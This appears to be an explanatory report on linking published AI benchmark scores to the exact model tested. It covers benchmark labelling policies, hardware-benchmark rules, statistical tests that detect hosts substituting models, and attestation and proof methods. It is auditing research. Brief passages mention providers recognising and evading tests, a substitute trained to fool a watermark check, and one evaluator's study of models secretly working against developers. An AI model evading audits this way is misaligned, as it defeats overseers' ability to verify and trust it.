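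Two labels also can't cover every harness. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on the same benchmark, but it completed all the levels in a harness that Nvidia made, according to TNW.

The labels also do not establish which weights ARC Prize tested. It published both scores on the day OpenAI launched Astra, so it almost certainly ran the tests before release. Its policy has no equivalent of Arena's written confirmation that the tested and released models are identical. ARC Prize had good reason to want such confirmation after it reported scores for a version of o3 that OpenAI never released.

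### What Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis record

Epoch AI reports its own results only for models it can run itself, which excludes models that a company uses only internally. It always tests a variant trained for chat or to follow instructions, never the base model, and names that variant in its results, for example Llama 3.1 405B Instruct.

Epoch publishes a log of each run for most of its own benchmarks, showing the model's answers and how Epoch scored them. FrontierMath is an exception, because publishing the full logs would reveal its private problems. Epoch uses an empty system prompt and the API's default temperature. Its published method has no rule for recording reasoning effort or handling access to models before release. For some other benchmarks, Epoch takes scores from outside organisations and links to the source of each one, but it can't check those runs in the same detail.

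Epoch's tests show why testers need to record their settings. Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. Epoch's average over 16 runs was 55%. Epoch thinks different settings caused the gap, but says the exact cause is hard to find because testers often leave out the prompt and temperature.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives the version number of the firm's overall index and of most of the nine tests in it, along with the number of questions and repeats and whether the questions are private. This matters because the firm revises its index often. It released version 4.2 the day after it published Astra's first score and has since moved to version 5.0, so two scores for the same snapshot may come from different sets of tests.

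The firm's listings can also include configuration. TNW quotes a score of 67 on its coding index for Astra running in the Codex harness, and a cost per task at maximum effort. Anyone repeating one of these tests needs those details as much as the test version. However, the harness and effort level don't identify the model snapshot, and if the model name is an alias, it could point to different weights a few months later.

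### Older rules for computer hardware

Hardware makers also publish results for products that customers can't buy yet, and three benchmark organisations have long-standing rules about this. These organisations measure the speed of computer systems rather than the abilities of AI models, but they too have to deal with differences between the product tested and the product sold.

**MLPerf** measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Its rules, in the text of May 2024, sort results by whether customers can get the hardware and software:

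| Category | What belongs in it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Systems for sale or rent that at least one outside customer has already received | The result stands |
| Preview | Systems that the company commits to making available soon | The company must enter the system again as "available", with equal or better performance |
| Research, development or internal | Everything else | The company must wait before entering the same components as "available" |

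A company with a preview result must submit a system that performs at least as well, allowing for noise, by the next round of entries, or by the first round after 140 days if that is later. Otherwise, MLPerf marks the preview result as invalid. The waiting period for internal components lasts until the round after next or for 221 days, whichever is longer.

An "available" entry can't use private software. In the other two categories, a company that uses private software must identify it by a checksum, a short code that works like a hash. Competitors also inspect each other's code and can object before publication.

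MLPerf also has a rule to prevent lost labels. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who compares results in public to identify any difference in category in the main text, table or figure. MLCommons can enforce this because it controls the MLPerf trademark. A similar rule for harnesses would have stopped companies from putting Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8% without an explanation.

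**SPEC**, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, publishes widely used tests of processors. Under the rules for its current test, SPEC CPU 2026, a company may publish a result for a system that hasn't shipped, but every component must be generally available within three months, and the company must give the expected dates. If a date slips past the limit, SPEC treats the result as non-compliant.

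SPEC also requires a company to replace the result if it learns that the final product will be more than 1.75% slower on an overall measure. Once the product has shipped, SPEC only encourages the company to report a slowdown. Under the same rule, an AI developer would have to correct a launch score if late changes made the released model worse, but not if an unannounced update made it worse a month later.

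Like ARC Prize, SPEC has two kinds of score. A "base" result uses one common set of optimisations for a whole group of programs, while a "peak" result lets the tester tune each program separately. A company that publishes a peak result on SPEC's website must publish the base result too. SPEC also limits the benefit of lucky runs by taking the median of three runs or the slower of two. In its launch table for Astra, OpenAI instead gave the highest score at any reasoning effort.

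SPEC assumes that testers are honest, and relies on peer review and on disclosures detailed enough for others to repeat the test, rather than on independent auditors. Its licence applies these rules to every result a company makes public, wherever it appears, unless the company clearly labels the figure as an estimate. AI leaderboards have much less control, since a developer can usually put its own score on a launch page without asking anyone.

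**The Transaction Processing Performance Council** (TPC) sets tests for database systems and has the strictest checks of the three. It made independent audits compulsory and, at the same time, banned "benchmark specials", which are features that a company builds for the test and not for ordinary customers. Tech Monitor reported at the time that the council's chief executive, Kim Shanley, thought lax enforcement had damaged its credibility. SPEC also bans benchmark specials.

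TPC (2024) requires a full disclosure report with enough detail for another member to recreate the result. Before publication, a certified auditor or, for some types of test, a review board must approve the result. A new auditor normally has to score at least 85% on an exam and serve an apprenticeship. The company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, which is a conflict of interest. Competitors can also challenge the result during a review period, and a company can't avoid the review by withdrawing its result.

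The TPC also requires a company that makes a significant change to a published result to send all members a message that clearly summarises what changed, though the company doesn't have to explain why. This rule would have helped readers of OpenAI's Astra page, where several scores changed within a day of launch.

### An unreleased AI model under MLPerf's rules

Suppose FrontierMath had used MLPerf's categories and OpenAI had entered o3 when it announced the model's 25.2% score on December 20, 2024. OpenAI could not have entered o3 in the "available" category, because customers could not buy it.

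OpenAI intended to release o3, so it could have chosen "preview". The 140 days would have ended on May 9, 2025, so the deadline would have been June. OpenAI released o3 in April, in time to enter it, but the released model would have had to match the December score of 25.2%, allowing for noise. Epoch measured about 10% for the released model. Unless OpenAI could close that gap with settings that customers could buy, the organisers would have marked the December score as invalid. Objecting that the released o3 was a different model would probably not have helped, because OpenAI would have been admitting that it never released the model it previewed.

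Entering o3 as an internal system would have been safer. The 25.2% score could have stayed on the list permanently, though every public comparison with an available model would have had to mention the category. The waiting period applies to the same components, so it probably would not have affected the April release of o3, which had different weights. A developer unsure what it would ship would therefore have good reason to choose this category, and readers would have known from the start not to expect that score from the product.

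The time limits would need to change for AI. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and followed it with Fable 5.1 and 5.2 within six months, which is less than MLPerf's 221 days. Arena's two-week deadline suits that pace better.

The categories also fit some access tiers badly. MLPerf doesn't count a product as available if customers need special "early access" approval, so Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers only to vetted users, would probably not qualify. It couldn't be a preview either unless Anthropic planned to open it to everyone, so it would fall into the internal category with prototypes that no customer has used.

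## Can an outsider tell from the answers which model is running?

Benchmark organisations such as Arena mostly have to take a developer's word that the model behind an API is the one they tested. Since 2024, researchers have looked for better evidence in the answers themselves, using statistical tests that often cost less than a dollar to run. These tests have found many services whose answers don't match the model they name. How much a test can prove depends on which of three questions the tester is asking:

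1. Is this service running the open model it names?
2. Has this service changed since last month?
3. Is this the model behind a past score?

### Why a name proves little

The simplest check is to ask the model what it is. A language model can't inspect its own weights, so its reply depends on its training and on the system prompt, where a host can write any name. Even a truthful reply is usually too vague to identify the exact model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues point out that such questions miss differences in size, version and quantization (*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, 2025).

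Many APIs return a model name with each answer. The provider's software fills in that field and can simply copy the name from the customer's request.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 where the developer doesn't sell them, without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers. The code called the reseller's web address but kept the official model name, so the name doesn't establish which model the researchers actually received.

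### Comparing two sets of answers

A two-sample test gives stronger evidence. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted reference copy of the model, then checks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. A model may answer a prompt differently each time, but over many attempts two copies of it should give each answer at about the same rate.

Take an invented example in which the prompt asks for a number from 1 to 10. The reference copy says 7 in 60% of its answers, and a cheaper substitute says 7 in 40%. The tester collects 200 answers from the reference and 200 from a service that has secretly switched to the substitute. If both sets show their expected shares, the calculation is:

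*pooled share of 7s = (0.60 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.50*

*standard error = √(0.50 × 0.50 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.05*

*z = (0.60 − 0.40) / 0.05 = 4.0*

The standard error is the typical size of a chance difference between the two shares, and z is the number of standard errors between them. Two copies of the same model would produce a z of 4 or more, in either direction, about once in 16,000 tests.

Now suppose the service sends only 10% of requests to the substitute. Its share of 7s becomes 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.58, just two percentage points below the reference. The pooled share is 0.59, and the number of answers needed from each side for the same z is:

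*n = 2 × 0.59 × 0.41 × (4.0 / 0.02)² ≈ 19,000*

More generally, if *s* is the substituted share, *d* is the difference between the two models' rates and *p* is the pooled share, then:

*n ≈ 2p(1 − p) × z² / (s × d)²*

The sample needed is roughly proportional to one over the square of the substituted share, *s*. In this example, the tester needs about 3,100 answers from each side to detect 25% substitution and about 1.9 million to detect 1%.

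However, collecting more answers doesn't show what caused the difference. A host running the genuine model at a slightly higher temperature might also return 7 in 58% of its answers. The tester would find the same gap and couldn't tell from it whether the host had substituted another model.

### Checking a host against downloaded weights

Open models are the easiest to check because anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights and run a reference copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the two-sample idea into a practical audit. In their main experiments, they used 25 prompts, each asking for the continuation of a Wikipedia passage, and collected an average of 10 answers per prompt from both the reference copy and the model being checked.

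They compared answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both had the same character or token, a token being the small unit of text that a model reads and writes. From these counts they calculated a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy:

*discrepancy = average similarity within the service's answers + average similarity within the reference's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets*

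If the service is running the reference model, its answers should resemble the reference model's answers about as much as they resemble each other, so the discrepancy should be close to zero. A tester can estimate how large a discrepancy chance alone could produce by shuffling the answers between the two groups many times and recalculating the discrepancy each time.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, with the false-alarm rate set at 5%. It detected a median of 77.4% of cases in which they had quantized a model or added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in its text. When they replaced the whole model, the test detected every swap except those between close relatives, such as the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, where it succeeded about three-quarters of the time.

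In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints, where an endpoint is one model served by one host. The endpoints covered four Llama models at nine companies. Eleven differed from Meta's published weights at both of the precisions the researchers considered acceptable, including all four of Perplexity's endpoints and three of Amazon Bedrock's four. Every endpoint at Together AI passed. The paper discloses a conflict of interest because co-author Liang co-founded Together AI.

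Quantization, a watermark or a badly implemented setting could each have caused a failure, so the result doesn't mean that a third of hosts had swapped the model. Some differences were large, though. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. A large distance doesn't necessarily mean worse answers, since the distances were only moderately related to differences in scores on a coding test.

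A trivial formatting difference can also cause a failure. When Zhu and colleagues applied Gao and colleagues' test to a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service, the test reported a difference in every trial. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer. Once they put the space back, the share of trials with a reported difference fell to 21%.

Their own method, the rank-based uniformity test, is less sensitive to such details and needs only one answer per prompt from the service. It works as follows:

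1. Send 100 ordinary prompts to the service, once each.
2. Generate 100 answers to each prompt with a local copy of the claimed model.
3. Score every answer by how high its tokens come in the local model's list of likely next tokens.
4. Find where the service's answer ranks among the 100 local answers to the same prompt.

If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly, with about as many answers in the bottom tenth as in any other tenth. Bunching suggests a different model or different settings.

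Zhu and colleagues varied the share of the service's answers that came from altered models between 0 and 100%, and averaged the detection rate across those shares. For versions of three small models compressed to 4 bits per weight, the average was between 39% and 64%. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, it was about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. A tester who needs to know the exact precision therefore can't rely on this method, although an 8-bit copy may score almost the same as the original on many benchmarks.

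### Allowing for honest differences between hosts

Hosts set their own temperatures, add default system prompts and penalize repetition, often without documenting these choices. A test that compares a host with a single reference setup can therefore wrongly flag a host that is serving the right weights. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by testing whether a service's answers fit any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations of the claimed model.

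The method assumes that a change of settings shifts all the answers a little, while partial substitution leaves most answers unchanged and adds a few very odd ones. The tester uses a local copy of the claimed model to calculate how improbable each of the service's answers is. The tester then finds the temperature at which the batch looks normal, which removes much of the effect of the host's settings, and counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too improbable. The tester flags the service if the count exceeds what the genuine model would produce in 95% of trials under any of the legitimate configurations.

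Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 endpoints for the open models Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. They classed these endpoints as honest based on the hosts' documentation and a short technical check, so some could have been serving a different model without disclosing it. An audit took 200 requests, less than 16 cents in API charges, and a few minutes on a local graphics chip. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at any endpoint.

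Mei and colleagues measured detection by mixing in real answers from other models. With 10% of answers substituted, their method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and request type. They also adapted the tests by Gao and by Zhu to allow for the same range of legitimate configurations. On short answers, neither adapted test detected any of the main substitutes at 10% substitution. Because Mei and colleagues ran the rival tests themselves, the comparison is only moderate evidence that their method is better. It is stronger evidence that a test loses much of its sensitivity when it has to allow for legitimate differences in configuration.

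Their results also fit the inverse-square rule, since halving the substituted share roughly quadrupled the number of requests needed. With short answers and a smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash, as the substitute, they detected 10% substitution in 53% of audits with 100 requests. Detecting 5% substitution about as often, in 57% of audits, took 400 requests. The method needs far fewer answers than the number-guessing example because a sentence or paragraph carries much more evidence than a single digit.

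The threshold is hard to set. When Mei and colleagues left repetition and similar penalties out of the configurations they counted as legitimate, they flagged the endpoint run by Qwen's own developer in 27% of audits of short answers. An auditor who didn't know that developer's settings could have accused it of faking its own model.

The other result concerns Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. With longer answers at default settings, Mei and colleagues detected 10% substitution in 69% of audits when the old model's answers came from an outside host, but in almost none when they came from the developer's platform. Even at 25% substitution and 400 requests, they detected the developer-hosted version only 7% of the time. Both sources supplied the same release, so in the first case they were probably detecting, in part, how the outside host served the model. This is a serious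 weakness for checking version labels, because an older release of the same model is one of the most likely to be running under a wrong label.

### Checking closed models against the developer's API

Nobody outside the developer can run a reference copy of a closed model such as GPT-5, so the best available substitute is the developer's own API. A tester can use it to check a reseller but not the developer.

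Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used LLMmap to test 24 endpoints at three shadow APIs, which resell access to models. LLMmap is a fingerprinting tool that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match in a library of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (46%) matched a model other than the one named. At two of the resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 most closely resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In a separate trial with three known substitutions, LLMmap wrongly flagged endpoints running the named model 3% of the time, a rate that would explain fewer than one of the 11 mismatches. It missed 5% of substitutes, while the test by Gao and colleagues missed 19%.

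But four of the 11 endpoints matched a larger or newer model than the customer asked for, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller trying to save money would have little reason to make that substitution. LLMmap may have misidentified these four, or the resellers may have been careless about which version they supplied.

A correct fingerprint match doesn't guarantee a usable benchmark score. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the closest match was the right model at all three resellers. But on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the resellers' versions scored about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's API. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues could not establish the cause. A researcher who used one of these resellers and checked only the fingerprint would have published the lower score under the correct model name.

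*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) describes a much cheaper fingerprint based on the same principle as the number-guessing example. Language models are bad at choosing at random, and different models favour different answers. Asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47. Bruckner used ten such tasks, including colours, cities and coin flips, in four languages, and collected about 326,000 answers from 165 models for $34.44.

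A model's fingerprint is how often it gives each answer. Bruckner compared fingerprints using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common. Two halves of the same model's answers were typically 0.14 apart, compared with 0.46 for different models.

A tester then has to choose a cutoff. At the cutoff where the rates of false alarms and missed substitutes were equal, both were 7.3% with all 40 prompts (about 600 one-word answers) and 10.6% with only eight prompts (about 120 answers). If substitution is rare, even a 7.3% error rate would produce many false accusations. For example, if 50 of 1,000 endpoints were fakes, the tester would catch about 46 of them but also flag about 69 genuine ones, so a flagged endpoint would more likely be genuine than fake.

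The errors also increase when the trusted reference and the service run on different hosts. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of hosts that claimed to serve the same model, and ten pairs were further apart than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner says these ten differ more than two distinct models typically do, which overstates the result, because the cutoff comes from unusually similar models. GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure was 0.39 away from GPT-4 on OpenAI's own API. Azure is an official channel for OpenAI's models, so even a distance that large is poor evidence of a fake.

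Bruckner had to exclude models that always reason before answering, because hidden reasoning can change the first word the customer sees. That rules out OpenAI's o-series, including o3.

### Watching a service for changes

A tester without a reference copy can still compare a service's current answers with its past ones. This also works for closed models, if someone started saving answers before the change.

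In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent each service the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, along with log-probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each of several possible tokens. These figures fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers compared averages over time and used random shuffling to judge whether a shift was larger than chance would produce.

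In experiments on small open models, this method could detect a single extra training step. Using it to check one endpoint every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

Chauvin and colleagues watched 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected open models, and none occurred at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The 37 changes are therefore unconfirmed. Some may have been harmless, such as one at the host Chutes that seems to have altered only how the service converted tokens into text. The method can't distinguish new weights from new chips or software.

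It also requires log-probabilities, which only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter supplied. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They look for prompts to which two first tokens are almost equally likely. At a temperature of zero, a model normally starts its answer with the same token every time, but for these prompts it sometimes uses one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can favor one token enough that the other stops appearing.

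The search for such prompts succeeded on 78% of 131 endpoints. Once they are found, a check takes 15 requests, three for each of five prompts. On a benchmark of deliberately altered models, the method separated changed from unchanged models far better than the test by Gao and colleagues at the same cost. It failed on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible.

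The researchers then monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On January 29, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. Together AI announced the change, but a researcher who kept using the old name and didn't read the changelog would have published the new model's results under the old model's name.

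### Marking a model's output in advance

A cooperative developer can make its models easier to identify. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, put an identifying mark in the reasoning summary that a model shows alongside its answer. An auditor assigns each model a secret list of words, covering about 30% of its vocabulary, then trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words more often in its summaries. The auditor can later count the listed words in a published summary to check whether it fits the claimed model.

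This method detected an average of 97.5% to 100% of substitutions, depending on the subject, among four models with 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, with the false alarm rate set at 1%. It still worked fairly well when words were deleted or sentences were reordered. Rewriting the summaries bilingually reduced the average detection rate to 79%. In the worst case, a substitute trained to imitate the marked summaries passed as the claimed model 63% of the time.

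The mark is evidence only about the summary, so if the provider generates the answer separately, a genuine summary could accompany another model's answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues also define a model's identity by its family and size, so the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick would count as the same model. The method could help in an audit the developer has agreed to, but it would need a finer definition of identity to distinguish checkpoints.

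### Which of the three questions can the tests answer?

| Question | What the tester compares | Open model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this service running the open model it names? | The service's answers with those of the downloaded weights | Usually, if the substitute is quite different and handles many of the requests | Does not apply, though a tester can compare a reseller with the developer's API |
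| Has this service changed since last month? | Today's answers with saved ones | Often, but not what changed | Often, unless the service hides too much of the output |
| Is this the model behind a past score? | Today's answers with those from the scored run | Only if someone kept the weights or answers, and the settings | Rarely, because few outsiders have answers from the scored run |

A difference in the answers is evidence that something has changed or that a label is wrong. A pass is weaker evidence, because it means only that this test found no difference in this number of answers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues make the same point about their own results, and add that a reseller could switch models after passing.

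Every test that works without the provider's help also assumes that the provider treats the tester's requests like everyone else's. A dishonest provider that recognised a test could treat it differently. Testers can reduce this risk by using ordinary prompts, as Zhu and Mei do, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tried their method against a provider that fully understands it. Some providers' terms of service may discourage this kind of testing.

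The question about past scores matters most for capability claims and is the hardest to answer. Llama 4 Maverick was unusually easy to check because LMArena had published many of the experimental version's answers and anyone could give the released version the same prompts. A two-sample test would very likely have shown a difference, but not whether further training or a system prompt had caused it. For o3-preview, only OpenAI and its invited testers could have saved any answers to compare.

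Independent evaluators could make their scores easier to trace by saving a baseline from the same endpoint on the day they run a benchmark, which would cost a few cents. Some already have suitable data. Epoch AI's 16 runs of GPQA Diamond on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, gave more answers per prompt than Gao and colleagues used. If an evaluator publishes such answers with the exact settings, others can check whether the endpoint still behaves the same way, as long as the provider offers it.

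Outsiders can't use a baseline of answers to verify which model produced the scores in a developer's launch table. Monitoring from launch day could provide good evidence that the service hasn't changed since then. But the developer may have run its tests a week earlier on another checkpoint, and outsiders have no answers from that checkpoint to compare. To link the tested checkpoint to the public service, they would need the developer's own records or a technical proof such as hardware attestation.

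## Can records, secure hardware or inspectors tie a score to a model?

A developer that wants to prove which model it tested can publish a hash of the weights, run the test on secure hardware, attach a mathematical proof to the score, or let outside inspectors into its offices. All four need the developer's cooperation, but they differ in cost and in whom the reader still has to trust.

### Committing to secret weights

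A developer can identify its weights publicly without revealing them, using a technique that cryptographers call a commitment. It picks a long random number *r*, joins it to the file of weights *w*, and publishes a hash of the two together:

*c = hash(r, w)*

Outsiders can't work back from the hash *c* to the weights *w*. The random number *r* also stops anyone with a leaked copy of the weights from hashing it to confirm that it is genuine. Later, the developer shows *r* and *w* to an auditor, who repeats the calculation. If the result is *c*, these are the weights the developer committed to, because nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash under a modern function such as SHA-256.

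For a benchmark score, the procedure could run like this:

1. Before testing, the developer publishes one commitment for each checkpoint and another for the settings, such as the system prompt, reasoning effort and harness.
2. After the test, it signs a record containing the score, the date and the matching commitments.
3. It adds the record to a transparency log, a public list that others copy, so that nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed.
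4. At release, it states which commitment covers the model on sale, and an auditor checks that statement against the weights on its servers.

If OpenAI had logged its scores for GPT-6 Astra this way, Forlini would not have needed the Internet Archive to find the revisions.

A commitment proves which weights the developer named on a certain date, but not that those weights produced the score. A developer could commit to the model it plans to sell and then run the test on a stronger one. To catch that, the auditor would have to repeat part of the test or examine the original run logs. The developer could also test several checkpoints and log a commitment only for the best one. A benchmark organisation with private questions could make this harder by refusing to start a test until the commitment is logged, and by publishing every result.

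Hashing a terabyte of weights takes about 17 minutes at one gigabyte a second. The developer also has to keep old checkpoints and let an auditor examine them, but the auditor can do this on the developer's premises so that the weights never leave.

Readers can hash downloadable weights themselves, so they don't need an auditor. A signature adds evidence of who published the file. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model, then signs the list of hashes. Publishers can record the signature in a public log. Nvidia signs models in its own catalogue this way.

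A model file's hash changes when the weights are compressed or saved in another file format. A mismatch therefore proves that two files differ, but the models may still behave almost identically. A host that serves a compressed copy needs a further record connecting that copy to the original.

When Abraham and Bucknall searched for a public way to confirm which weights were in use, they found that sellers of closed models have been slower to adopt any of this.

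### A signed score from secure hardware

Unlike a commitment, secure hardware can provide evidence that particular weights produced a particular score. Cai and colleagues (2025) argued for secure hardware in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, which studied how an auditor could tell whether a provider is serving the model it names. They concluded that tests of a model's text output alone fall short when the substitution is subtle or the provider adapts to the test. A hash of the weights would reveal even a switch to an older release of the same model, which those tests can miss.

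Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working prototype. It uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. An audit works as follows:

1. The sealed environment starts from a published software image and creates a new encryption key. The secure chip signs the key together with hashes of the firmware and the image.
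2. The developer and the auditor check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they expected.
3. The developer sends its weights in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with the test code and questions. Neither sees the other's material.
4. The environment hashes everything it has received and runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated area where the test code can't interfere with the measurements.
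5. The chip signs a statement that joins the score to the hashes of the weights, code and questions. The environment publishes it in a transparency log.

A second sealed environment serves the model to customers. It downloads the log entry and won't run if the hash of its weights doesn't match. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking the weights, the audit score, the customer's prompt and the answer. The customer can check that statement to confirm that the answer came from the audited weights.

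Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in an Amazon enclave that could use only ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the same model on a graphics chip (GPU) without the protection. The cost of 100,000 tokens rose from $0.12 to $5.80, or about 48 times. Switching from the GPU to ordinary processors raised the cost 21.7 times, which is the figure given in the paper's abstract, and the enclave then roughly doubled it.

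Most of this overhead comes from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs with built-in protection to cost perhaps five times as much as normal. *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA H100 GPU* (2024) found that switching on the chip's protection slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%, but it tested ordinary use of a model, without the hashing and logging of an audit. Model size was a more serious obstacle in 2025, because the largest models need many GPUs and Schnabl and colleagues could not count on protection that spanned several. Nvidia designed its later Blackwell chips to remove that limit.

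The prototype also tested a different version of the model from the one customers might buy, which is the problem it was meant to solve. To fit the model into the enclave, Schnabl and colleagues compressed it to 4 bits per weight. They propose that a developer could audit the compressed version and sell the full one, with a signed statement that the compressed version was made from the full one. But the compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while the paper gives both 54.6% and 58.9% for the uncompressed model. With 500 questions, chance could easily explain the smaller gap but would rarely produce the larger one. The signed statement proves where the compressed model came from, but customers would still be buying a model with a somewhat different score.

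Readers also have to trust the maker of the secure chip. In the prototype, Amazon both made the chip and owned the computers. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such chips, for example by measuring their side effects or confusing their memory addresses. Running an audit on several makers' hardware would let readers choose which signature to trust, but it would also give thieves more chances to steal the weights, since breaking one system is enough to leak them.

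Scheduling can also be an obstacle, because secure enclaves still require all the parties to be online at the same time (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*).

Apple already uses attestation on a large scale to protect privacy. Its Private Cloud Compute service handles AI requests that an iPhone can't answer by itself. The phone sends data only to servers that can prove they run software listed in a public log. The service doesn't connect a model to a benchmark score, but it shows that a company can attest its servers for a mass-market product.

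### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip maker. It lets one party prove that it correctly calculated a model's answer to a question from the model's weights, without revealing the weights.

The developer publishes a commitment to the weights. It translates the model's arithmetic into a very large system of equations, which hold only if every step was correct. For each answer, it then computes a short proof that the equations hold for the committed weights, the question and the answer. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof. If the questions are private, the developer can include the marking in the proof and reveal only the final score.

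Even with a proof, a developer could cheat by generating 20 answers to a question and submitting a proof for only the correct one, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. The rules could prevent this by requiring random numbers from a public source that releases them only after the developer has committed to its weights. The proof covers a version of the model with rounded numbers, because proof systems work with whole numbers and the original model does not. The rounding is usually small, but a careful evaluator would need to measure its effect on the score.

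Speed is the main obstacle. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang proved a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes per answer, a 500-question test would take a little over five days on one machine. Newer systems are probably faster, and a developer can spread the work over many machines. But today's leading models are probably much larger, and they may write hundreds of thousands of tokens on agent tasks.

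Schnabl and colleagues chose secure hardware partly because they considered zero-knowledge proofs orders of magnitude slower. Charnock and colleagues think both tools probably need to become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them at scale. For now, the proofs look most useful for small models, or for spot checks on a few questions that an auditor picks after the test.

### Inspectors inside the company

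People with enough access could check a score's model label without new technology. In October 2026 Anthropic gave what it calls employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions.

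Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that when the stakes justify it, Anthropic may share design details after internal approval.

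METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticise publicly without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, is in the lowest of three access tiers and needs approval before it publishes.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16, 2026 in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the task, they can see some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including checkpoints, source code and evaluation data, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces much of OpenAI's description of the four tasks:

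| Organisation | What it will examine | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, evaluation results, researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error | Relevant checkpoints, records of training and test runs, monitoring records |
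| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception | Selected models, tests and results, safety documents, researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models, through Goodfire's own analysis software |

None of these tasks includes matching a published score to a model version. METR's work at Anthropic also concerns risk. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* makes proposals on alignment, control of internal AI agents, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR might check a capability score if Anthropic used it to argue that a model was safe, but would have little reason to check a coding score in a launch table.

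The check would take little work. An inspector could pick a published score, find the log of that run, and hash the checkpoint recorded there. The inspector would then hash the weights on the servers customers use and check whether the hashes and settings match. The inspector wouldn't need to know the model's design, so Anthropic's main restriction on METR would not prevent this check.

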